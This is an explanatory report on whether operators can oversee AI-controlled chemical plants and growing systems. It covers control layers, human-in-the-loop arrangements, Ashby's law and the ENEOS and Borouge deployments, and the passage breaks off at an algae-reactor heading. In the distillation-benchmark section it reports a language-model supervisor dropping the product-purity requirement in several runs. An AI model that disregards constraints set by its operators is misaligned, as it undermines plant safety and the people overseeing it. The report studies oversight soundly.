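# Human Oversight of AI-Managed Industrial Systems: Can Operators Manage Them Alone?

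## What does it mean for an AI to run a plant, and what is left for the operator?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations run around the clock, and automatic controllers make nearly all the small adjustments that keep them steady. The operator, the person on shift, watches the plant from a control room, answers alarms and steps in when the controllers cannot keep the plant steady. Over the past decade, some owners have added learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulations rather than from rules written by an engineer. An AI-managed system is a production system in which such a model chooses operating targets or actions while people supervise. Some chemical plants, data centres, greenhouses and algae farms now work this way, at least in part. Supporters argue that large systems of this kind are too fast, too interconnected or too thinly staffed for people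 to run without AI. If people cannot run a system without AI, they may also be unable to check the AI that runs it.

A very small plant is enough to show the parts of a control system. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Dynamics of a Heated Tank with Proportional Integral Differential (PID) Control* simulates a well-stirred tank with liquid flowing through it at a constant rate. A heater warms the liquid, a thermocouple measures the temperature at the outlet, and a controller adjusts the heat. Suppose the heat comes from steam in a jacket around the tank, and a valve sets how much steam enters.

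### The control layers

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), arranges process control in four tiers. The bottom tier consists of field devices, which for the tank are the thermocouple and the steam valve. The next tier is regulatory control, which is built from feedback loops. In each loop, a controller compares a measurement with its setpoint (the target value, say 60 °C), calculates a correction and sends it to the valve. The usual rule for the correction has three terms (proportional, integral and derivative) and is called PID. AIChE estimated that the world had about 5 billion PID loops.

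The digital version, as APMonitor's *Proportional Integral Derivative (PID)* gives it, is

u = u₀ + K·e + (K/τ₁)·Σ(e·Δt) − K·τ₂·(ΔT/Δt)

Here u is the valve opening, u₀ the opening when the controller took over, e the error (setpoint minus measured temperature), Δt the time between readings, and ΔT the change in temperature since the previous reading. Engineers tune the loop by choosing K, τ₁ and τ₂.

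Say water enters the tank at 20 °C and the valve sits 40% open, which holds the outlet at 60 °C. Each extra percentage point of opening eventually warms the outlet by one degree. Now the feed turns colder, to 10 °C, and a minute later the thermocouple reads 59 °C. With K at 4 points per degree, τ₁ at 10 minutes and τ₂ at half a minute, the correction is:

- proportional: 4 × 1 = 4 points
- integral: (4/10) × 1 × 1 = 0.4 points
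- derivative: −4 × 0.5 × (−1) = 2 points

The valve moves to 46.4%, but water at 10 °C needs an opening of 50% to reach 60 °C. With the proportional term alone, the tank would settle at 58 °C, because an error of two degrees holds the valve at 48%, which heats the water to only 58 °C. The integral term removes this error by growing while the tank is too cold, until it has added the missing ten percentage points. The derivative term reacts to how fast the temperature is falling, and engineers often leave it out because it amplifies measurement noise.

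The layers above the formula handle whether 60 °C is the right temperature and what the rest of the plant is doing. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes the traditional solution, advanced regulatory control, which links simple loops with a handful of standard elements. In a cascade, the tank's temperature controller sets the target for a faster loop that controls the jacket temperature, instead of moving the valve itself. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes this arrangement as common in chemical reactors. Feedforward measures the incoming water and opens the steam valve before the tank cools. A selector compares the outputs of two controllers and passes on, for instance, the lower one, so that a limit on jacket pressure can take precedence over the temperature target.

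Model predictive control (MPC) handles several variables in one calculation. A mathematical model predicts how temperature, level and pressure would respond to different sequences of moves, and an optimiser picks the best sequence that stays within the limits. The controller carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements at the next reading. In tutorial slides at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Skogestad writes the quantity to minimise as Q(y − yₛ)² + R(Δu)². The first term penalises distance from the setpoint, and the second penalises large moves. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), MPC usually adjusts the setpoints of PID loops, which then control the valves.

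Real-time optimisation, a higher layer still, minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, usually for a plant in steady state. If a hotter tank gives a better product but burns more steam, this layer works out whether 60 °C or 63 °C is more profitable at today's prices. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the optimiser finding the setpoint, MPC steering towards it, and the regulatory layer carrying out the moves within seconds.

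Few plants have the full control stack. Skogestad's NTNU lecture slides, *Supervisory control*, describe real-time optimisation as rarely used, MPC as much less common than people around 1990 expected it to become, and manual control as still common. Skogestad, a critic of MPC, also argues that simple elements can control complex processes with only limited information. Both points matter for judging AI, because an operator turning valves by hand is easier to outperform than well-designed conventional control, which uses fixed, engineered rules or models.

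The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers and has its own sensors, logic and valves. At the tank, it might be a second thermocouple that shuts a second steam valve at 90 °C, regardless of who or what opened the first one. This kind of automatic shutdown, called a trip, should leave the plant in a safe state, in which no harm follows if everyone walks away. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s, trips at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa or a reactor temperature of 175 °C.

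### Where the AI enters

A learned model can support or replace any of the control layers, and how much it affects the operator's job depends on what the model is allowed to change.

An AI that acts as an adviser does not control any equipment. Evonik, a German chemical company, described such a system in November 2026. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software now recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. The company reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

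When the AI chooses setpoints, it takes the place of the optimiser, MPC, or the operator who types in the numbers. It might lower the tank's setpoint from 60 °C to 57 °C and leave the PID loop to get there. The vendor Imubit sells a controller that writes to a plant's existing advanced control or to its distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the ordinary loops. A vendor's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026* (2026) describes agents that produce new setpoints every few minutes.

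As a direct controller, the AI moves the valves itself. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used AI this way on a distillation tower since 2022, and Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the software, announced its formal adoption a year later. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the AI was introduced. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose the tower because PID and advanced control had not solved that problem, and it did not change the loops that already worked. For six months the AI only advised, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. Then it took over the valves, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic safety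 cut-outs) still active. Operators can switch it off. Yokogawa (2025) has since reported several such agents controlling gas treatment at a Saudi Aramco plant.

Almost all public information about these installations comes from the companies that sell or own them. This information is good enough evidence of what the AI is connected to, but weaker evidence of how well the AI works.

### Two different kinds of AI

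The ENEOS controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a toy process much like the tank. The process has a state (its temperature and concentration), a choice of actions (such as high coolant flow) and a penalty for straying from the target or wasting energy. High coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten, but otherwise a disturbance leaves it unchanged. The algorithm searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the lowest expected total penalty over time.

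An MPC controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained policy has done most of that computation during training and needs little more to choose each action. The trial and error usually happens in a simulator, as it did at ENEOS, so the policy still depends on how accurately the simulator represents the plant. Bloor and colleagues also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that a process will be stable or settle exactly on its setpoint. Common methods for keeping a process within limits do so only on average, which is typically not enough in engineering. These weaknesses have led to interest in hybrids, where a learned policy sets targets and a conventional controller enforces the limits.

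A language-model agent, by contrast, reads a description of the plant's condition and answers in words and commands. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, put several such models in charge of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, above its ordinary control loops. When an alarm went off, and otherwise every two hours, the model received a summary of measurements, trends and alarms. It returned one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It could change any of nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had designed beforehand, start one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not operate valves directly. A separate program checked each proposed action against fixed limits and, for changes to setpoints or loops, simulated the next six hours before allowing it.

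The two are not interchangeable because they work on different time scales. In Alhazmi's set-up, the loops acted every 36 seconds, while the language model's decisions came at least 15 minutes apart. Alhazmi notes that a language model placed directly inside a fast feedback loop offers no guarantee of stability. But these models had no special training for the plant, and moving the agent to another process would mean rewriting only the part of its instructions that describes the plant. The agent is meant to help with the operator's diagnosis and judgement, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller does a narrow job that an operator used to do by hand.

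### What the operator does on a shift

Even without AI, an operator in a modern plant seldom steers the process directly. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes the role in chemical plants and refineries as supervision, plus control actions that follow written regulations. At the tank, a shift would begin with a handover from the previous crew. The operator then makes routine checks by scanning the trends on the screens, comparing instruments that should agree, and asking a colleague outside to look at a pump or take a sample. Alarms interrupt this work, and the operator must decide whether each one matters, though a large plant can produce far more of them than one person can read.

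Start-ups are more demanding. PID control works well near a steady state, where a linear approximation of the process is good enough, but a cold, half-empty tank is far from that state. The operator therefore fills the tank, opens the steam valve by hand and switches to automatic control once the temperature is close to its target. If the operator switches too early, the valve may stay fully open while the controller's integral term accumulates a large correction, and the temperature then overshoots. Controllers commonly include a safeguard against this, but someone still has to judge when the plant is ready for automatic control.

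An abnormal situation is a disturbance that the normal automatic controls cannot correct on their own. Suppose the thermocouple starts to read five degrees low. The controller opens the steam valve until the display shows 60 °C again, but the water is really at 65 °C. An operator might notice that the tank is using too much steam for the amount of water going through it, or that the safety system's thermocouple reads higher. More automation of the same loop would not help, because the loop is already responding correctly to a wrong reading.

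Alhazmi writes that control-room operators still handle most abnormal situations in continuous chemical plants. The work includes leaving alone the disturbances that will correct themselves. Vendors are now trying to automate this work too. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) gives the company's account of a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, where AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. Honeywell expects each operator to cover more of the plant as a result, and less experienced staff to fill in for retiring veterans. If that works, AI will have moved from the routine part of the job to the part that conventional automation left to people.

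### Watching and acting

An operator can keep varying degrees of control over an AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements for AI in critical infrastructure, any of which could be used at the tank.

| Arrangement | The person's part | At the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | The AI proposes 57 °C, and nothing changes until the operator accepts |
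| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | The AI sets 57 °C itself, and the operator can restore 60 °C or switch it off |
| Human in command | Fixes goals, limits and escalation rules | Engineers allow the AI 55 °C to 65 °C and decide when it must hand over |
| Human out of the loop | No routine part | The AI adjusts the steam valve within built-in limits, and nobody follows the moves |

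Sharma and Pursiainen regard the difference between an operator in the loop and one on the loop as the crucial one. If the operator is distracted, the AI's proposal waits for approval in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second. ENEOS moved from the first to the second when the AI's six months of advice ended, but people were in command throughout because engineers had also set the AI's limits. Sharma and Pursiainen expect such mixtures, and would keep mandatory approval for decisions with serious consequences.

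Approval is not always the stronger safeguard. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that a person whose job is to approve a computed decision may add only the appearance of oversight to an automatic process. They distinguish control from oversight, which people often treat as the same thing. Control means that a person or mechanism constrains or directs the system before or while it runs. Oversight means examining what the system does in order to detect failures and get them corrected. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some means of control, even if only an off switch.

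In a control room, control means acting on the process directly, and oversight means watching something else act on it and correcting it. The ENEOS operators used to control the tower by moving two valves every quarter of an hour, and now they oversee the AI that controls it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a task layer, where the AI does its work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. The oversight layer extends well beyond the control room. An operator can override one bad setpoint, while an engineer who reviews months of records can retrain the model that produced it.

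Real oversight takes knowledge, time and the authority to change what the system does. Authority is easy to supply, since a plant can install an override switch. How much time the operator has depends on how quickly the process can do harm. Knowledge may be the hardest to supply. When the AI moves the tank to 63 °C, the operator has to be able to tell whether the change is a clever saving or a mistake. Manheim and Homewood observe that a second reviewer can make up for the first one's slips, but that further review does not help when the reviewers do not understand enough to recognise the failure.

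## Do large industrial plants need AI to control them?

Most large plants run without AI today, so the claim that they need it takes some argument. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A large plant has more fast-changing, interacting variables than people can track.
2. Operators cannot get around this by simplifying the task, dividing it up or leaving it to conventional control.
3. AI can do the task reliably.

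If all three are true, the plant needs AI. If simplifying the plant, dividing it or using conventional control would work, the owner can run it without AI. If none of these would work and AI is unreliable, nobody can run the plant safely, and the owner should build a different one.

A large plant such as a refinery needs automatic control because it has too many variables, changing too quickly, for operators to work every valve by hand. Engineers met that need with PID loops long before anyone trained a model to run a plant. Outside a few narrow tasks, there is little public evidence that large plants also need AI.

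### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller can be too simple for the plant it controls. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) expressed this idea mathematically as the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different possibilities, such as how many disturbances could hit a plant or how many responses an operator has available.

Suppose the feed to the heated tank can cool the outlet by 0 to 11 °C in whole degrees, so there are twelve possible disturbances. The steam valve has only four settings, which warm the outlet by 0, 3, 6 or 9 °C. With an undisturbed feed and the lowest setting, the outlet is at 60 °C. The table shows the outlet temperature for every combination. Each row covers three disturbances, and the operator's best choices are in bold.

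| Feed cools the outlet by | Steam adds 0 °C | Steam adds 3 °C | Steam adds 6 °C | Steam adds 9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 °C | **60, 59, 58** | 63, 62, 61 | 66, 65, 64 | 69, 68, 67 |
| 3, 4 or 5 °C | 57, 56, 55 | **60, 59, 58** | 63, 62, 61 | 66, 65, 64 |
| 6, 7 or 8 °C | 54, 53, 52 | 57, 56, 55 | **60, 59, 58** | 63, 62, 61 |
| 9, 10 or 11 °C | 51, 50, 49 | 54, 53, 52 | 57, 56, 55 | **60, 59, 58** |

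Each column contains twelve different temperatures, so an operator who never touches the valve will see all twelve. To get the same temperature after two different disturbances, the operator must use different settings. With four settings, any one temperature can result from at most four of the disturbances. Twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least 12/4 = 3 temperatures, which here are 58, 59 and 60 °C.

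In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, as V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). For the tank, the minimum is 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Neither a smarter operator nor a computer can beat this limit with the same four settings. Ashby points out that the law does not depend on experiment, because it only describes which arrangements of a table are possible.

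Ashby expected the law to matter most when the regulator is much smaller than the system it regulates. One or two control room operators in charge of a chemical complex fit that description, so the law somewhat supports the claim that people cannot cope. How much depends on whether the plant meets the law's assumptions.

One assumption is that every disturbance needs its own response, so no temperature appears twice in a column. Real plants absorb some disturbances passively. For example, a large mixing tank upstream would average out brief cold spells in the feed. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this buffering as an extra term, K, which reduces the minimum variety of outcomes to V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K. If every temperature appeared three times in each column, four settings could be enough to hold the tank at a single temperature, since 12/(3 ×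 4) = 1.

The count also treats the disturbances as separate possibilities, but Ashby warns that a first estimate of their variety may be too high because disturbances often occur together. A cold night might chill twenty feeds at once, so one rule for cold nights could replace twenty separate responses. The number of outcomes also does not show whether any of them is harmful. If the product is fine anywhere between 58 and 60 °C, the four valve settings are already enough.

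The operator's job is harder than the law implies, because the regulator in Ashby's table knows which disturbance has occurred before choosing a response. In a real plant, identifying the disturbance is often the hard part. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for good control but doesn't guarantee it.

Ashby's discussion of repeated disturbances is the most useful part for deciding whether a plant needs AI. A water bath might face only three kinds of disturbance: a draught, sunshine, or a cold object dropped in. If 400 disturbances occur in a year, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to plan for individually, but a machine with three fixed responses can handle them all. Ashby concludes that the person responsible for the bath can either regulate it or build a machine to do so, and for a water bath a thermostat is enough.

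The law can therefore show that a plant needs more capacity for control than one person has. A learned model could supply that capacity, but so could several thousand PID loops or a second operator. One advantage of a learned model is that an engineer doesn't have to work out what it should do in each kind of situation, as they would for a conventional controller. Training can produce a response for every state that the simulator reaches, although whether those responses are right depends on the simulator.

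### Speed, complexity and shortage of staff

Companies give different reasons for wanting AI in their plants, and the reasons support different conclusions.

Plants need automatic control to react quickly, but they usually don't need AI for that. PID loops make the fast adjustments, and learned models mostly make slower decisions above them. The ENEOS operators adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes, a pace people can easily manage. Evonik's system is a partial exception. Evonik reports that its detailed simulations can take hours, which is too slow to be useful when the feed's composition keeps changing, while its trained models give a recommendation within seconds. Even there, the operator has time to read the recommendation and decide.

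Complexity is a better reason to use AI. In one of Evonik's applications, the plant separates 1-butene from a mixture of molecules with very similar properties. The process steps affect one another, and operators cannot directly observe much of what happens inside the equipment. Operators have traditionally run such plants with a safety margin, using more energy than necessary to be sure they meet the product specification. Evonik's models help them run closer to the specification. This has saved about 6% of steam so far, and the project team believes the savings could eventually reach 9 to 18%. But operators could already make the product without AI, although they used more steam because the process was complex. Google's data centres also had working cooling systems before the company put AI in charge of them.

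A staff shortage is a different kind of reason, because it concerns the labour market rather than the limits of human ability. JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*, a trade-magazine report on the first ENEOS test, quotes Masataka Masutani, then head of production technology at the plant's owner, on the ageing of the people who keep plants safe and the lack of people to replace them. Honeywell makes a similar case. If experienced operators are leaving and nobody is available to replace them, AI may be the cheapest solution, but the owner could also raise pay, train more people, or use conventional automation for some of the manual work.

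Sometimes the workload comes from a badly designed system. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial at Nvidia's headquarters, an office building. According to Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, eight or nine people per shift were clearing security alarms, of which 90 to 95% were false. Honeywell trained a language model to separate the real alarms from the false ones. This may well have been a good solution, but the building needed it because its alarms were so poor. Fixing the sensors and thresholds would also have reduced the work. The AI agents also found that the heating was running when it was warm enough outside not to need it. Once someone knows that, an ordinary rule using an outdoor thermometer can correct it.

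### How far conventional control can go

Large plants are easier to divide than their size suggests. Ashby observed that large natural systems tend to consist of loosely connected subsystems, and control engineers use the same structure when they give each part of a plant its own control loops. Managers similarly assign each operator a section. Dividing a plant this way works less well when the sections strongly affect each other.

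PID remains the standard tool for individual loops, and *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that no other control technology is as widely used in industry. It proposes combining reinforcement learning with a PID controller instead of replacing the controller. PID has trouble with strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state in the range where the plant needs to run. For these processes, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes a conventional alternative, MPC with a nonlinear process model. A plant where PID fails therefore does not necessarily need AI.

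*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared PID, MPC and a language model on the same simulated distillation column. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling, and this one has to deliver a pure product at both the top and the bottom. The controller can adjust two main flows, the liquid returned at the top and the vapour boiled up from below.

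The two flows interfere badly, so two separate control loops tend to disrupt each other. A change in the returned liquid affects the purity at the top about 36 times as much when the vapour flow stays fixed as when a second controller is adjusting the vapour to hold the bottom purity constant. Rosenthal notes that controlling different combinations of flows would reduce the interference, but kept this arrangement because it is the usual one for comparing controllers. An engineer designing a real column could choose a combination that is easier to control.

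MPC handled the interference well at the column's normal operating point. Its deviation from the target purity, added up over time, was 0.122 across five scenarios, compared with 0.836 for carefully tuned PID loops. But the linear MPC tuning that worked best at the normal operating point did badly far away from it.

Rosenthal then let a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose new purity targets every five minutes, while MPC carried them out. The results depended heavily on the job:

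- When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the language model accumulated roughly a third of the error of MPC alone (36% at the upper end of the confidence interval).
- When the column had to stay on target despite disturbances, the language model accumulated about ten times as much error as MPC alone (16 times at the upper end).

A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also rejected disturbances poorly. In a smaller test, adding the language model above PID loops made the response to every disturbance worse than with PID alone. DeepSeek's model sometimes dropped the purity requirement, in six of ten runs under one set of conditions, until Rosenthal added a line to its instructions. Rosenthal recommends MPC as the default and would use a language model, with a separate safety check, only where the plant needs new targets.

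The test used one simulated column, and stronger language models might do better. It also used linear MPC for comparison, so it doesn't show whether nonlinear MPC could have matched the language model at reaching the new targets. Still, it is more useful than a comparison with manual control. It identifies a job where AI may add something to a good conventional controller, and a much more common job where AI made things worse. In Alhazmi's trials on the Tennessee Eastman plant, language models respond to faults, which is a different part of the operator's work.

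### The ENEOS tower

AI took over a job that operators had been doing by hand at the ENEOS Materials tower, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

The first test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, the AI controlled the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. Operators making one adjustment every 15 minutes would have had to attend to the valves more than 3,000 times in that period.

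ENEOS resumed the test after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and ran it for almost a year in total. Yokogawa reports that the AI stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer. It also kept working, without a new model, after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without any problems caused by the model.

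Yokogawa reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. A footnote in its announcement defines the baseline as the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure applies to that task, not to the steam use of the whole plant.

The 40% steam saving comes from comparing the AI with people turning valves by hand. Yokogawa says PID and advanced control could not do the job, while Control Global later reported only that they had not fully solved it. Neither account includes results from a well-designed conventional controller on the same tower. Nonlinear MPC might have saved less steam than the AI, or just as much. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the saving required a learned model and how much came from no longer doing the job by hand.

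The test doesn't show that the operators couldn't run the tower themselves, either. They did so before ENEOS introduced the AI. They used more steam, and Yokogawa's statement that the AI eliminated off-specification product suggests that they sometimes missed the quality target too. Those are good reasons for ENEOS to prefer the AI. But ENEOS also kept the option of switching it off and returning to conventional operation, which only makes sense if the tower can run without it.

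The case supports the claim that AI can be reliable, at least for a narrow and well-chosen task. Four years is a long time for a continuous process, and it includes maintenance shutdowns and several changes of season. However, the evidence comes from the owner and the supplier, who don't report how often operators have intervened since the first test. The AI also worked alongside the plant's existing safeguards, so the record reflects both the AI and the safeguards. Sakura's own advice was never to depend on AI alone.

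### The Borouge pilot

Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi, agreed on a much broader project with Honeywell to build an AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (Honeywell, 2025). In January 2026, Borouge announced that a proof of concept at its Ruwais complex had succeeded in live production.

In August, Russ Ford of Honeywell gave a few more details in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026). He wrote that an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. It worked in closed loop, meaning it sent its decisions to the plant without waiting for a person. A reliable system of this kind would be a bigger step than the ENEOS tower.

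The companies have published very little that would show how reliable the agent is. Their announcements omit which part of the complex it controlled, how long the trial lasted, how many abnormal situations occurred, how many the agent got wrong, and how often an operator had to step in. The published description would fit an agent that corrected three minor disturbances in a week or one that handled hundreds over several months.

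Borouge says the trial indicates the potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. These figures are closer to forecasts than results, and Borouge doesn't explain how it calculated them.

Honeywell said in a June 2026 press release that its software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance in several pilots. Ford mentions a refinery in Texas where the warning came up to 10 minutes ahead. If these predictions are accurate, they weaken the case for letting the AI act alone. With ten more minutes, an operator could manage some disturbances that now develop too quickly, and could stay in control with the AI as an adviser.

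The stated aim, however, is to increase each operator's scope of responsibilities, which complicates the original argument. Suppose four operators each watch a quarter of a plant and can manage it without AI. The owner installs an AI and cuts the crew to two. Each remaining operator now has twice as much to watch, and the two may no longer be able to run the plant without the AI. The owner would have created that need by cutting the crew, so their reliance on the AI would not show whether the plant needed it in the first place.

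Honeywell is more cautious with its product for buildings. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg in October 2026 that the company had not yet enabled the software's autonomous mode, and that people would probably stay in the loop for another two to three years. Venkatarayalu also would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's conventional control system, which suggests that the company regards them as an addition to the conventional control that buildings already need. This caution doesn't contradict the Borouge announcement, because the products for buildings and chemical plants are different and have different customers.

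### Building a simpler plant

People who argue for AI control usually take the plant's design as given and look for a controller that can keep up with it. An owner who is building or rebuilding a plant can also design it to be easier to control. In terms of Ashby's law, the owner would reduce the variety of disturbances, or add buffering, instead of increasing the variety of responses.

The best-known argument that the plant itself is a cause for concern comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, including many chemical plants, will occasionally have serious accidents in which several small failures combine. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, for instance because one pump serves two purposes. In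 a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

Perrow doubted that better control could solve this. Tight coupling requires central control and quick, prescribed responses, but unexpected interactions require people close to the equipment who are free to investigate and improvise, and an organisation has trouble providing both. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts and interactions. The same worry applies to an AI that connects sections of a plant that used to run separately. Perrow still thought that society should tolerate and improve chemical plants rather than close them.

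Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, summed up his main idea for improving plants in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak". He argued that designers should use smaller amounts of dangerous material, or replace it with something safer, before they add equipment to contain it. They should also make plants simpler, with fewer opportunities for error.

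One of Kletz's examples is the manufacture of nitroglycerine. The old process used a stirred vessel holding about a tonne of explosive liquid, and an operator had to watch its temperature closely. Some operators sat on one-legged stools so that they would fall over if they dozed off. A later design mixed the ingredients continuously in a vessel holding about a kilogram. The flowing acid created suction that drew in the glycerine, so the glycerine slowed down when the acid did. The shape of the equipment mostly kept the proportions right, which in the old process had required a person or a control system.

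This approach weakens the claim that the task cannot be simplified, but it has limits. Rebuilding an existing plant costs far more than adding software to it. Growers have even less freedom to redesign their process than chemical engineers do, because the organism's biology fixes most of it. Kletz's and Perrow's concerns can also conflict. Removing a storage tank between two units reduces the amount of dangerous material on site, but it also removes the buffer that kept a problem in one unit from reaching the next.

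Much of the complexity in large plants exists because it saves money or energy. The ENEOS tower was hard to control partly because it had to use waste heat while keeping the liquid level steady. A tower heated only by its own steam supply would probably be easier to control, perhaps with ordinary PID loops. But it would use more steam, and saving steam was one reason for bringing in the AI.

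## Do algae farms, greenhouses and fish farms need AI to control them?

A greenhouse or an algae farm has far fewer valves than a refinery, and most of what happens there is slow enough for a person to follow. Control is still difficult because algae, tomatoes and salmon respond to several conditions at once, growers often can't measure how well the stock is doing, and it can die if the equipment stops. AI has beaten experienced growers in greenhouse trials, mostly by choosing more profitable setpoints. That is a good reason to use it, but the growers also produced good crops without it. The fastest dangers, such as a loss of oxygen in a fish tank, need simple automatic devices instead of a learned model.

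### Why growth is hard to control

Microalgae are microscopic organisms that live on light, carbon dioxide (CO₂) and dissolved nutrients. Companies grow them for food, animal feed, cosmetics and pigments. The review *Recent Advances in the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Microalgal Cultivation* (2025) reports that growth depends on how light, temperature, pH, nutrients and CO₂ interact. Growers have traditionally looked for good combinations by trial and error.

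Even two of these conditions are enough to cause trouble. Zocco, García and Haddad (2025), in *Circular Microalgae-Based Carbon Control for Net Zero*, use a standard growth model that includes only light, I, and nutrients, S:

μ = μₘₐₓ × I/(I + K₁ + I²/K₂) × S/(S + K₃)

Here μ is the growth rate (0.3 means the algae grow by 30% a day), and μₘₐₓ and the three Ks are constants for the species. Because of the I² term, more light helps up to a point and then does harm. If K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 400, the light term peaks at 0.5 when I is 200, and it is 0.32 both when I is 50 and when I is 800. An operator who sees growth slow to that level can't tell from the growth rate alone whether the algae need more light or less. A PID loop that added light whenever growth slowed would help when I is 50 but do damage when I is 800.

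The algae also block more of their own light as they multiply. Light fades exponentially as it passes through a culture, so if half of it gets through the first centimetre, only a quarter will once the density has doubled. A lamp setting that suits the culture one day may be too weak a few days later. *Machine Learning for Algae Cultivation*, from Fraunhofer IGB, a German research institute that runs outdoor algae reactors, describes this self-shading as very difficult to model.

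Measurement is another weak point. The most popular density sensor estimates the amount of algae from how much light the culture blocks. But cells change their size, shape and pigment as conditions change, so the reading can change even if the amount of algae doesn't. Measuring the oil or pigment inside the cells, which may be the reason for growing them, usually takes a laboratory test. Fraunhofer IGB calls the lack of cheap, reliable sensors for these contents its biggest challenge.

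One way around this is a "soft sensor", a program that estimates a missing quantity from others that are easy to measure. The automation company Festo describes one that calculates the amount of algae from readings such as temperature, pH and CO₂. Cameras may help too, because genetically identical cells in the same tank can behave differently and an ordinary probe gives only one reading for all of them. Northeastern Global News' *Scientists put algae to work making fuel* reports on a microscope that photographs cells as they flow past, while AI picks out the unusual ones. The researchers plan to compare tanks they control this way with conventionally monitored tanks, but have no results yet.

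### Harvesting

A farm harvests algae by drawing off part of the culture and replacing it with fresh water and nutrients. The density then follows a simple balance:

dX/dt = (μ − D)X

X is the density of algae in grams per litre, and D is the dilution rate, the share of the culture that the operator replaces each day. If the algae grow by 30% a day and the operator replaces 20%, a culture at 1 g/L gains about 0.1 g/L a day. If D stays above the growth rate μ, the operator removes algae faster than they can regrow, and the culture eventually washes out.

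Each litre yields D × X grams a day, so the operator wants a culture that is both dense and fast-growing. Self-shading makes this impossible. Suppose growth slows with density according to μ = 0.6 × (1 − X/3). The culture settles at the density where growth equals harvest:

| Share replaced each day | Density the culture settles at | Harvest per litre per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 g/L | 0.25 g |
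| 30% | 1.5 g/L | 0.45 g |
| 50% | 0.5 g/L | 0.25 g |
| 60% or more | 0 (washes out) | 0 |

If a week of cloud halves the growth rate at every density, replacing 30% of the culture a day removes algae faster than they can regrow, however thin the culture gets, and the density falls towards zero. Replacing 15% a day would keep it at 1.5 g/L.

A fixed rule can make this correction. If a controller harvests only when the density rises above 1.5 g/L, it will harvest less in cloudy weather. Rockwell Automation's *The Algae House*, a vendor's account of a building that grows algae on its façade, describes a control system that uses a light-based sensor to decide when to harvest. A fixed threshold works as long as the density reading is accurate and the best density stays the same. According to Fraunhofer IGB, the best density changes outdoors. In very strong light, a denser culture protects the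 cells, while in weak light a thinner one lets more light reach each cell. A model that predicts growth could therefore do better than a fixed threshold.

### Open ponds and closed reactors

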